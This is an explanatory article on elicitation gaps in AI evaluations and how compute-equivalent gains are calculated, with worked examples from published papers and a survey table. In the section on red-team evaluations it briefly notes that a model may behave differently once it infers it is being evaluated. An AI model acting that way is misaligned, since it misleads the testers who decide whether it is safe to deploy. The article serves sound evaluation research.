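# The size of elicitation gaps, measured in equivalent training compute

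## What the elicitation gap is and why it is counted in training compute

An elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test measured in an AI model and the capability the same model would show with better elicitation. Elicitation is everything people do to draw out a model's best performance, including how they word the request, which tools they let the model use, what software they build around it, whether they train it further on suitable examples, and how much computation they let it use on a task. Researchers often express the size of the gap in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A gap of ten means that better elicitation would raise the score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

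### How developers build and test a model

Most of the models concerned are large language models, which write text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers build them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in terms used by most of the field. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a large and varied collection of text, images or audio, and the model learns its patterns over weeks or months of heavy computation. Post-training makes the resulting "base model" useful. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of chosen material, such as radiological images for a model that will assist radiologists. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not.

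Inference is the use of a model after training. Each answer takes computation, and a model that reasons at length before answering uses more. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop, so it can work through a long task as an "agent". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as competition maths problems or bugs to fix in real software.

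Since January 2025, according to the same report, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, and less from model size alone. Testers can handle both well or badly, so a score probably depends more on the tester's choices now than it did when size explained most of the progress.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that solves a task is capable of it, but a model that fails may be capable of it too. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives examples in its elicitation guidelines. A bug in the agent's code may cut off the end of the task instructions. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would prevent. Or it may submit an answer without checking it, with plenty of its token budget unspent. In each case, a more careful tester would have got a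 better result from the same model.

A capability claim that omits how the model was elicited is a claim about a test configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, puts it. Some researchers now include this caveat with their own results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger token budgets and repeated attempts but only one plain scaffold, and presents its results as a conservative lower bound on what larger inference budgets can achieve.

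The lower bound can fail if a model memorised the answers during training or guessed well, and METR asks testers to look for signs of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better on tests than in practical work. This is nearly the opposite of an elicitation gap. A score is a lower bound only on what the model can do at tasks like those in the test.

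Safety decisions require an upper bound, because before releasing a model, a developer wants to know the most that anyone could do with it. In its example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems, METR (2024) lists the decisions that might depend on a score: whether to hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) at all, given the risk of theft, whether to use the model inside the company, whether to deploy it, and whether to build a stronger one. For any of these, the developer needs to adjust the capability it measured to estimate what somebody could plausibly reach. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the legal argument that the provider alone cannot carry the whole duty of foreseeing harm, because an outsider with a better scaffold, more compute or different ideas can exceed the provider's result. It says the provider should publish its result as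 a lower bound and disclose how it elicited the model.

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), how much a failed attempt should reassure testers depends on how often the procedure succeeds on a model that has the capability and how often it appears to succeed on one that doesn't. For example, suppose a hypothetical procedure never appears to succeed on an incapable model. If it works nine times in ten on a capable model, a single failure cuts the odds that the model has the capability to a tenth of what they were. If it works only one time in ten, the same failure cuts the odds by just a tenth. Testers can estimate the success rate with a positive control, a reference model that they know has the capability. That estimate is too high, however, if the model under test behaves differently once it infers that it is being evaluated.

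### Two gaps under one name

People use "elicitation gap" to mean either the performance that testers could have elicited with methods available at the time but didn't, or the performance that methods invented later will add to the same model.

To judge the gap on the day of the test, METR asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. Its guidelines sort failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures, like the software bug and the ethical refusal above, have an easy fix that works on almost any task. METR recommends that testers fix these and run the task again, or simply count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, with fixes that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes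 but may run out of budget. METR based this scheme on its experience evaluating models, had not tested it experimentally, and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

In experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, METR (2024) compared two open-source agent scaffolds with a very simple one of its own. With the same model, both open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse. A tester who had used either one alone would have underrated the model and had no reason to suspect it.

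Testers cannot close the part of the elicitation gap that comes from methods developed after their tests. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In 2021 researchers fine-tuned it to answer questions with the help of a web browser, and in 2022 they trained versions of it to follow instructions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the techniques that improved existing models. Even a faultless test of GPT-3 in 2020 would therefore have understated what people could get from it in 2022. Such improvements may come from the developer, between rounds of testing, or from reckless or malicious outsiders, who METR says have the most freedom when they have stolen the weights. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, whereas a provider that keeps the model on its own servers can at least monitor how customers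 use it.

Testers will shrink the gap on the day of the test if they have more time, more money or a second team. They can only forecast the later gap, and developers who take it seriously leave a safety margin below the level they think is dangerous. METR proposes checking such forecasts by comparing what people eventually got from the model with what the testers had projected.

In practice the distinction is not always clear. Testers may know that a thousand attempts at each problem would raise the score but be unable to pay for them. Some of METR's "real" failures might also yield to a scaffold that would take months of labour to build, so a determined attacker could get past them without inventing anything new. The distinction still affects how a published estimate can be used. A paper on a new prompting method measures how much the method improves models that were tested without it.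 If today's testers already use the method, their score includes that gain, and the figure is relevant to their remaining gap only as an example of how much the next invention might add.

### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues use the term "post-training enhancement" for a technique that improves a model after its initial training. Their classification of these techniques into five kinds is the usual one in the field.

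| Kind | What people change | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the model can use | A chatbot looks up today's exchange rate on the web before it answers |
| Prompting | The text that goes into the model | A student asks the model to work through a problem step by step |
| Scaffolding | The program that directs the model's work | A coding assistant splits a job into parts, runs its code and tries again when it sees an error |
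| Solution choice | How to pick among several answers | The model solves the same sum many times and submits the most common result |
| Data | The examples for fine-tuning | A firm has its best staff write replies to customers and trains the model on them |

The kinds of enhancement overlap, since an agent scaffold usually gives the model tools as well, and many scaffolds generate several candidate solutions and choose between them. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can try prompting and scaffolding, because neither changes the model's weights, whereas better data has no effect until someone fine-tunes the model on it. Developers can also train an enhancement into the model. In 2022, researchers got models to reason step by step by showing them worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train reasoning models to do this, so testers no longer have to ask for it.

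### Why the unit is training compute

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare. If a calculator raises a model's score by ten points on a maths test and a better scaffold raises it by ten points on a coding test, nobody can tell from the scores alone which improvement is larger. The maths test may have a cluster of questions just beyond the model's reach, which makes ten points easy to gain, while ten points on the coding test may separate one generation of models from the next. Some tests don't use points at all. Tests of language modelling often use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. To put all these improvements on one scale, Davidson and colleagues ask how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement. They call this factor the compute-equivalent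 gain (CEG).

The elicitation gap is measured in training compute because research on scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources used in training and the resulting performance, had found a strong link between training compute and general capability. A larger training run tends to raise scores on very different tests, so compute can serve as a common measure for all of them. Developers also know how much compute they used, and others can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of data it was trained on.

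The unit also fits the way people have framed safety rules. METR's example protocol includes a decision about whether to build an improved version of a model, and it expresses that step as, for example, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If somebody later finds an enhancement worth more than a factor of four, the existing model may improve by more than that step without a new training run to prompt a fresh evaluation. Davidson and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for proposals to regulate AI through large training runs, since a regulator who watches for big concentrations of chips would miss an enhancement that takes little compute.

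There are other ways to measure elicitation gains. METR compared its own gains with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is vivid but ties the scale to two products of one company. Its protocol scores agents by the length of task they can handle, in hours of human work, though METR concedes that human hours are not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model. Compute also has a weakness. Extra training usually improves a model across the board, while an enhancement can be narrow, as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A model with an enhancement equivalent to five times the compute on one benchmark is therefore not generally equal to a model trained with five times the compute.

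### The forerunner in game-playing agents

The idea of measuring performance in compute came from research on agents that learn to play games. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied whether such agents improve with scale as regularly as language models do in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, but the game scores made this hard to judge. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score five or ten points, but little more to score fifteen or twenty. The game's rules therefore make scores rise unevenly as training compute increases.

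Their solution was to replace the score with its price. They took a family of models, all trained in the same way but at different sizes, and defined the "intrinsic performance" of an agent as the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in that family to the same average score. The best results at each level of compute then fall on a straight line, but only because the definition puts them there. The finding lay in what remained. Across three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a toy task of recognising handwritten digits, intrinsic performance *I* approximately followed

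$$\frac{1}{I^{b}} = (n_0/N)^{p} + (m_0/E)^{q}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *E* is the number of interactions it has had with the game, and the other symbols are positive constants. With unlimited practice, performance grows as a power of model size, and with unlimited size it grows as a power of practice. The equation has essentially the same form as an earlier one for language models, so the change of unit had uncovered a regularity that the raw scores concealed.

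Some games need no such conversion. Earlier researchers had found that in the board games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, a simple function of the Elo rating, which ranks chess players by their results against each other, already follows a power law in training compute over a certain range. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) adapted Elo to single-player games and used it to predict the results of training runs with up to a hundred times more compute. These ratings can rise smoothly with scale, but they do not by themselves show how much training compute an improvement takes.

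Davidson and colleagues describe the CEG as a ratio of two intrinsic performances, one for the enhanced family of models and one for the original. Like intrinsic performance, the CEG depends on the model family, because the same improvement can be equivalent to a different amount of compute in models whose skill grows with compute at a different rate. Hilton and colleagues trained their own agents at many sizes and could see the whole curve of performance against compute, whereas Davidson and colleagues trained no models and had to rely on results published in other papers.

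## How a compute-equivalent gain is calculated

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG in four steps:

1. Test a model trained with compute *C* without the enhancement, and record its score *p*.
2. Test a model trained with the same compute *C* with the enhancement, and record its score *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to score *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

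An enhancement that changes nothing has a CEG of 1.

The definition assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer divides the compute between model size and training data to get the best score. If the larger plain models had too little data for their size, extra compute looks less useful than it is and the CEG comes out too high. The extra compute in step 3 must also go into general training, because training on maths papers to pass a maths test would itself be an enhancement.

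Steps 1 and 2 require only a test. Step 3 usually involves a model that nobody has trained, so the answer depends on the baseline curve, which relates training compute to score for models without the enhancement. The appendix to Davidson and colleagues' paper gives two procedures for calculating a CEG from published scores.

### Pair comparisons and fitted curves

In a pair comparison, the researcher looks for a small enhanced model that beats a larger plain one. If plain models improve with compute, *C′* must be greater than the larger model's training compute, because that model scored lower than the enhanced one. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's therefore gives a lower bound on the CEG.

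One such pair comes from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023). The paper introduced LATS, a scaffold in which a model tries several possible next steps, rates the result of each and continues from the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8 per cent and plain GPT-4 solved 80.1 per cent. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, so they put the CEG above 10. This bound depends on their estimate, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

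The appendix has rules for choosing which pairs of models to compare. The two models should share an architecture and a training method where possible. If a paper reports several plain baselines, the researcher uses the best one, which lowers the CEG. The researcher excludes pairs in which a second enhancement contributes to the score, and tests graded by another language model. Of the pairs that remain on a benchmark, the researcher keeps the one with the highest ratio, since the highest lower bound is the most informative. If the larger plain model still scores slightly higher, the ratio can still serve as a rough point estimate, as long as the lead is small compared with the overall effect of scale.

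The bound also depends on which models exist. Google trained its PaLM models at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If an enhanced 8-billion-parameter model beats the 62-billion model, its CEG is above about 7, and if it also beats the 540-billion model, its CEG is above 67. If the true value were 60, the comparison would show only that it exceeds about 7. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, call the result a soft lower bound, because papers tend to present the tasks on which their method does best. The CEG on an ordinary task may well be smaller than the bound.

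The other procedure gives a point estimate. The researcher fits a curve *P* = *f*(*C*) to the plain models' scores and reads it backwards, from the enhanced model's score to the compute that would produce it:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{f^{-1}(P_E)}{C_E}$$

Here *P<sub>E</sub>* is the enhanced model's score and *C<sub>E</sub>* is its training compute. Davidson and colleagues ask for plain scores at three scales or more, and for a simple curve that fits them well. Their usual choice is log-linear, which means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If a tenfold increase adds *s* points and the enhancement adds *g* points, the formula becomes

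$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\,g/s}$$

With only two plain models, whose compute differs by a factor *R* and whose scores differ by *G* points, the same line gives *R*<sup>*g*/*G*</sup>.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, plain models score 40 per cent at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 50 per cent at 10<sup>25</sup>, and an enhancement lifts the smaller model from 40 to 47 per cent. A tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, so a seven-point gain is equivalent to seven tenths of an order of magnitude of compute. The CEG is therefore 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 5.

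The gain in points is in an exponent, so a small error in the score becomes a multiplicative error in the CEG. If the enhanced model's true score is 45 per cent, the CEG is 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2, and if it is 49 per cent, the CEG is 10<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 7.9. Those scores are each two points from 47 per cent, which is within the error expected from the choice of questions alone. For a score near 50 per cent, that standard error is 2.2 points on a test of 500 questions and 5 points on a test of 100.

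Errors in the baseline also affect the CEG. If the larger plain model's true score is 48 per cent, the slope falls to eight points and the CEG rises to 7.5. If it is 52 per cent, the CEG is 3.8. Errors have a larger effect when the baseline is flatter. Where a tenfold increase in compute adds only four points, a two-point error in the enhanced score multiplies or divides the CEG by more than three.

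Davidson and colleagues point out that it would be equally valid to define the gain as how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match the plain one, rather than how much more a plain model needs to match the enhanced one. The two definitions would give different results if, for example, enhanced models gained 14 points for each tenfold increase in compute while plain models still gained 10.

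| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain model | Enhanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23.5</sup> | 35% | 40% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 40% | 47% |
| 10<sup>24.7</sup> | 47% | 57% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 50% | 61% |

A plain model needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to score 40 per cent and an enhanced model needs 10<sup>23.5</sup>, so the enhancement reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10<sup>0.5</sup>, about 3.2. The usual definition gives a factor of 5 because it compares the two curves at 47 per cent, where the gap in compute is larger. The two definitions would agree if both models gained ten points per tenfold increase in compute.

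*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares training methods rather than post-training enhancements, uses the version based on saved compute. It treats the CEG as a function *f*(*C*), where the better method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match what the older method achieves with *C*. In the invented example, *f* is 3.2 at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 5 at 10<sup>24.7</sup>. Writing the gain as a function of compute helps avoid mistaking the growth of models for improvement in a method. An innovation that helps large models more will appear to get better over the years as models grow, even if nobody has changed it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) keeps Davidson and colleagues' definition but separates advances that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. A CEG measured on small models is a poor guide to the value of the second kind.

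### Three calculations from published results

**Process-based verification.** A verifier is a model trained to rate candidate solutions, so that a system can generate many and submit the one rated highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a verifier for MATH, a set of school competition problems. Outcome supervision trains it on whether the whole solution is correct, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is correct. The enhancement is the switch from outcome to process supervision.

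The researchers worked with models based on GPT-4 and with small models pretrained on roughly 200 times less compute. With outcome supervision, according to Davidson and colleagues, the small system solved 52 per cent of the problems and the large one 72 per cent. Process supervision raised the small system's score by about 8 points. If a factor of 200 buys 20 points, 8 points cost

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

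The line is based on two scales instead of the three specified in the appendix. Lightman and colleagues tested on 500 problems, and a two-point error in the gain would move the CEG to about 5 or about 14. They also saved money in the small-scale experiments by using the large verifier instead of people to produce the labels. The small system's score therefore depended partly on a model that took 200 times as much compute to pretrain. Anyone without access to such a model would have to pay people for the labels.

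**LATS on HotpotQA.** HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 scored 32 per cent with ReAct, a simpler method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches. The best version of LATS reached 71 per cent, a gain of 39 points. For the baseline, Davidson and colleagues went to Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, who had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HotpotQA with plain prompting. The scores were 22.4 and 37.2 per cent, a difference of about 15 points for an estimated tenfold difference in compute. The result is

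$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because the line has only two data points. Other figures from Chen and colleagues show how much the estimate could change. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 17 points when the models were asked to reason step by step, which would make the CEG about 200, and 10.6 points with ReAct, which would make it about 4,800. The ReAct figure is arguably the most appropriate, since LATS is being compared with ReAct, but it gives the least believable CEG. Lifland and colleagues get about 1,800 for the same version of LATS with the same 15-point slope, because they measure its gain over plain prompting rather than over ReAct.

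The 39-point gain is also open to question. The LATS experiment used 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly five points. The agent could make up to 50 attempts, and the test environment indicated after each answer whether it was right. ReAct scored 38 per cent when it also had repeated attempts, and using that score as the baseline would cut the gain to 33 points and the CEG to about 160. The calculation also extrapolates the line far beyond the data. The best plain score is 37 per cent, but the calculation estimates how much compute a plain model would need to reach the equivalent of a score 39 points higher than ReAct's.

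**Minerva on MATH.** In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by training PaLM further on web pages and scientific papers that kept their mathematical notation. They also tried majority voting, which means submitting the most common of many answers. These are the scores on MATH and on GSM8k, a set of easier word problems. "8B" stands for 8 billion parameters.

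| Model | MATH | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4% | 33.0% |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | 56.5% |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Minerva 8B with majority voting | 25.4% | 28.4% |

On MATH, Minerva 8B beats PaLM 540B, which took about 67 times as much compute to train as PaLM 8B, so the pair comparison puts the CEG above 67. Three plain PaLM models are enough to fit a curve, and Davidson and colleagues' log-linear fit gives a CEG of 1,700, or 1,200,000 with majority voting. By the latter estimate, Google would have had to train a plain PaLM model with about 18,000 times the compute of its largest one to match Minerva 8B with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

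These figures reflect how much the baseline model's score rises with compute, rather than the size of the improvement. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's score by almost the same amount on both benchmarks, 12.6 points on MATH and 12.1 on GSM8k. For GSM8k, however, Davidson and colleagues report a CEG of 5, and simply interpolating between PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B gives a little over 2. A tenfold increase in compute raised PaLM's score by nearly 29 points on GSM8k but only about 4 on MATH. At 4 points per order of magnitude, a 12.6-point gain is equivalent to more than three orders of magnitude of compute, and majority voting takes the total to about six.

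### Straight lines and curves

A score cannot go below zero or above 100 per cent, so the baseline on most tests is probably S-shaped. Weak models get almost everything wrong, and extra compute barely raises the score. In the middle, models become able to answer many questions at about the same level of compute, so the score climbs quickly. Near the top, only the hardest or faulty questions remain, and the curve flattens again. A straight line can fit only one part of this curve.

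PaLM's scores on MATH lie on the bottom stretch of the curve. A line fitted there has a shallow slope, and extending it to 14 or 25 per cent assumes that progress would stay that slow. If the true curve was about to steepen, plain models would have reached those scores with much less compute than the line predicts. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same three PaLM scores, with a floor at zero and a ceiling at 100 per cent, gives a CEG of roughly 200 for Minerva 8B, where the line gives 1,700. With majority voting, it gives roughly 1,000, where the line gives 1,200,000. These figures are also extrapolations, since no plain PaLM model scored above 9 per cent, but they show that the CEG depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the published scores.

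Near the top of the curve, the error depends on which part of the curve the line is fitted to. A line fitted to the steep middle overestimates the gains from plain training and makes the CEG too low. A line fitted to the flat top has a shallow slope and gives a very large CEG. That figure may be correct in the sense that no realistic amount of plain training would produce the same score, but it reflects the test more than the enhancement. On some tests, scores fall as models grow. The calculation then fails, and Lifland and colleagues note that the CEG can be infinite.

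For HumanEval, Lifland and colleagues replaced the straight line with a sigmoid, a standard S-shaped curve:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$$

They fitted it to eleven models, from GPT-Neo at 6.4 per cent to GPT-4 at 79 per cent, and found *k* = 1.164 and *x*<sub>0</sub> = 3.600. These values match their data if *x* counts the orders of magnitude by which training compute exceeds 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The curve then passes 50 per cent at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The CEG of an enhancement that lifts a score from *p* to *p\** becomes

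$$\log_{10}\text{CEG} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

On this curve, the compute needed to gain a point depends on the model's starting score. Scores rise at a rate of about 29 points per tenfold increase in compute near 50 per cent, but only about 5.5 points at 5 or 95 per cent. Moving from 45 to 55 per cent takes a little more than twice the starting compute, while moving from 85 to 95 per cent takes eleven times the starting compute.

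Lifland and colleagues estimate a CEG of about 20 for LATS on HumanEval. The sigmoid gives a similar figure, about 19, for GPT-4, whose score they record as rising from 79 to 94.4 per cent. A straight line through the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without LATS would give about 3 for the same rise, because it assumes the last few points are no harder to gain than those in the middle. For GPT-3.5, which rose from 48.1 to 86.9 per cent, the sigmoid gives about 49. The CEG of the same scaffold on the same test therefore depends on the model, and both sigmoid values are compatible with the pair comparison's "above 10".

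Although the sigmoid is a better shape for the curve, the data behind it are poor. The eleven models come from several developers, who trained them in different ways. PaLM 540B scored 26 per cent, but the fitted curve gives 44 per cent for a model with its training compute. The 79 per cent for GPT-4 is an average from four papers, which reported scores of 67 to 87 per cent for the model without enhancements. On the sigmoid, that range corresponds to a tenfold difference in training compute, so differences in how the four teams tested the same model produced a spread as large as many of the enhancements' CEGs. For most other benchmarks, Lifland and colleagues had too few scores to fit a sigmoid and went back to pair comparisons or a straight line over a short stretch of the curve.

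### The two costs that go with each gain

A CEG measures only the benefit of an enhancement. Davidson and colleagues therefore report two costs beside it, both in compute.

The one-time compute is the compute used for any fine-tuning, as a share of the compute for the original training. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so the share can be estimated by comparing token counts. In process-based verification, the verifier processed 800,000 labelled steps twice. At about 50 tokens per step, that makes 80 million tokens, or about 0.001 per cent of the 10 trillion guessed for GPT-4's original training. Prompting methods and scaffolds such as LATS need no fine-tuning, so their one-time compute is zero.

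Minerva required much more one-time compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate it at about 10 per cent of pre-training compute, based on 710,000 chip-hours of fine-tuning and 7.4 million of pre-training. The share was larger for Minerva 8B, the small model that produced the CEG figures. It was fine-tuned on 164 billion tokens, 21 per cent of the 780 billion used to pre-train PaLM.

The inference multiple is the compute the enhanced model uses on a task divided by the compute the model used before the enhancement. Like the CEG, it depends on the baseline. Process-based verification has a multiple of 1 because the outcome-based verifier it replaces rated just as many candidate solutions. Either verifier would use hundreds of times as much compute as a model that answers once. With majority voting, Minerva 8B answered each MATH problem 256 times, so the CEG of 1,200,000 came with an inference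 multiple of 256.

Estimates of the multiple can also differ. Davidson and colleagues estimated it at 80 for LATS on HumanEval, based on up to eight rounds of five candidates, with two model calls per candidate. Lifland and colleagues counted 21 calls per round, for a total of 168, and report that the developers of LATS confirmed the number.

Which cost matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants a dangerous result once can accept a multiple of 168, because a single task uses almost no compute compared with a training run. A company that serves millions of customers needs the extra compute for every request. Neither figure includes human labour, which can be the larger expense. The 800,000 step labels for the process-based verifier would have taken more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

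Whether something counts as a post-training enhancement also depends on how much compute it uses, since with no limit on fine-tuning one could train a better model and call it an enhancement. Lifland and colleagues set the limits at 10 per cent of the original training compute and 100 times the original inference compute. They describe these numbers as very arbitrary, and LATS on HumanEval exceeds the inference limit, using 168 times the original compute by their own count.

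## The 2023 estimates and how far they can be trusted

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues published the first broad set of CEGs, covering techniques that other researchers had introduced between 2020 and 2023. They ran no experiments, so they could use only the comparisons already in published papers.

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, this usually took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Some enhancements needed no extra inference compute, while others multiplied it by up to about 200. The survey concluded that enhancements can, with little extra training, provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much pre-training compute.

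The table gives the survey's estimates, in the order tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time compute | Inference multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | above 20 on facts, maths and dates; 1 on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | above 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text (RETRO) | above 43 on one dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
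| Few-shot prompting | 2 to above 26 | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | above 9 on several benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| LATS agent | above 10 on HumanEval | 0 | 80 |
| Verifier that rates 100 answers | above 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process-based verifier | 8 on MATH | 0.001% | 1 |
| AlphaCode's training and selection methods | 6 on programming contests | 0.45% | under 2 |
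| Minerva's maths and science text | 5 on easier benchmarks, above 67 on harder ones | 10% | 1 |
| Learning from a larger model (Orca) | 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
| Self-written coding puzzles | above 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | above 3,900 on preference ratings; 1 on many benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

Several of these numbers are ratios between model sizes. Few-shot prompting and the answer verifier both have a CEG above 26 because each enabled a GPT-3 model with 6 or 7 billion parameters to beat the 175-billion-parameter version without the enhancement. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train. The comparison could not have given a higher bound, since OpenAI made no larger GPT-3.

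### What the figures compare

Toolformer is a language model with fewer than 7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It beat the largest GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks for factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. On more general questions it beat a model trained with seven times as much compute. It did not do significantly better at translation, even with a translator. A single enhancement can therefore have a CEG of 1 or of more than 20, depending on how much it helps with the task being tested.

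For WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, which gives the CEG of 13. Both sides of that comparison had the browser, so the figure measures the value of extra demonstrations and is weak evidence of how much a model gains from having a browser at all.

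In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt. On two benchmarks, one about everyday physics and one about conversations on a passage, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters that was given several examples beat a model twice its size that was given one or none. That gives a CEG of about 2. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the same 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples beat the largest GPT-3 model with none, which gives the bound of 26.

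The verifier in the table comes from a 2021 experiment on GSM8k. A model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it, the verifier, rated them. Together they solved more problems than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Generating and rating 100 solutions explains the inference multiple of 200. Since inference compute is roughly proportional to model size, the small system used about seven times as much compute on each problem as the large model did. With enough use, the extra inference compute would eventually exceed the training compute saved.

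The InstructGPT figure is the largest in the table and probably the least informative. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to make its answers more like those that human judges preferred. In the judges' comparisons, fine-tuning improved the results more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two to get 3,900, although the largest model in the comparison was only 130 times the size of the smallest. They also call the metric overly optimistic, because the reinforcement learning optimised for the preferences of human judges. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on two summarisation benchmarks, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3,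 which gives a CEG above 130. Many other language benchmarks showed little or no improvement.

### Two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting

The survey contains two separate estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead the model to reason step by step. This makes the technique the best test of these figures.

The estimate in the table uses scores from the paper that introduced the technique, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei and colleagues (2022). On GSM8k and another set of word problems, the technique improved PaLM 62B's score by more than switching to PaLM 540B did. Google had trained the larger model with about nine times as much compute, so the CEG is about 9. A benchmark of statements about sports gave the same figure. On a task that required joining letters from several words, the technique improved the score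 by more than switching from PaLM 8B to PaLM 540B, which used 67 times as much compute. The other maths and common-sense benchmarks in the paper showed smaller gains.

In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the exercise with scores from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023), which tested models of several sizes with and without chain-of-thought reasoning on eight sets of questions. On seven of the eight, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2, with a median of 1.4. The lowest value was for MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and the highest was for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations.

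The eighth set, AQuA, consists of algebra word problems and gave a CEG of 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues call meaningless. A value this low would normally mean that the technique had cancelled most of the benefit of training, but they report that it raised the score of the model with 175 billion parameters by more than ten percentage points. The CEG is low because, without the technique, that model did worse on AQuA than the model with 52 billion parameters. The baseline curve therefore slopes downwards, and a higher score on it corresponds to less compute.

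They attribute the difference between the two estimates partly to how Google trained PaLM. Google trained every PaLM model on 780 billion tokens, which is about 13 tokens per parameter for the 62-billion-parameter model but only 1.4 for the 540-billion one. The compute-optimal ratio is roughly 20, a figure that *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) takes from earlier research on scaling. A model trained near that ratio could have matched PaLM 540B with less compute, so the true CEG is below 9.

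The two estimates also share no benchmarks, and seven of the eight in the appendix involve little maths or symbol manipulation, the tasks where writing out the steps helps most. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of undertraining from the effect of the choice of questions.

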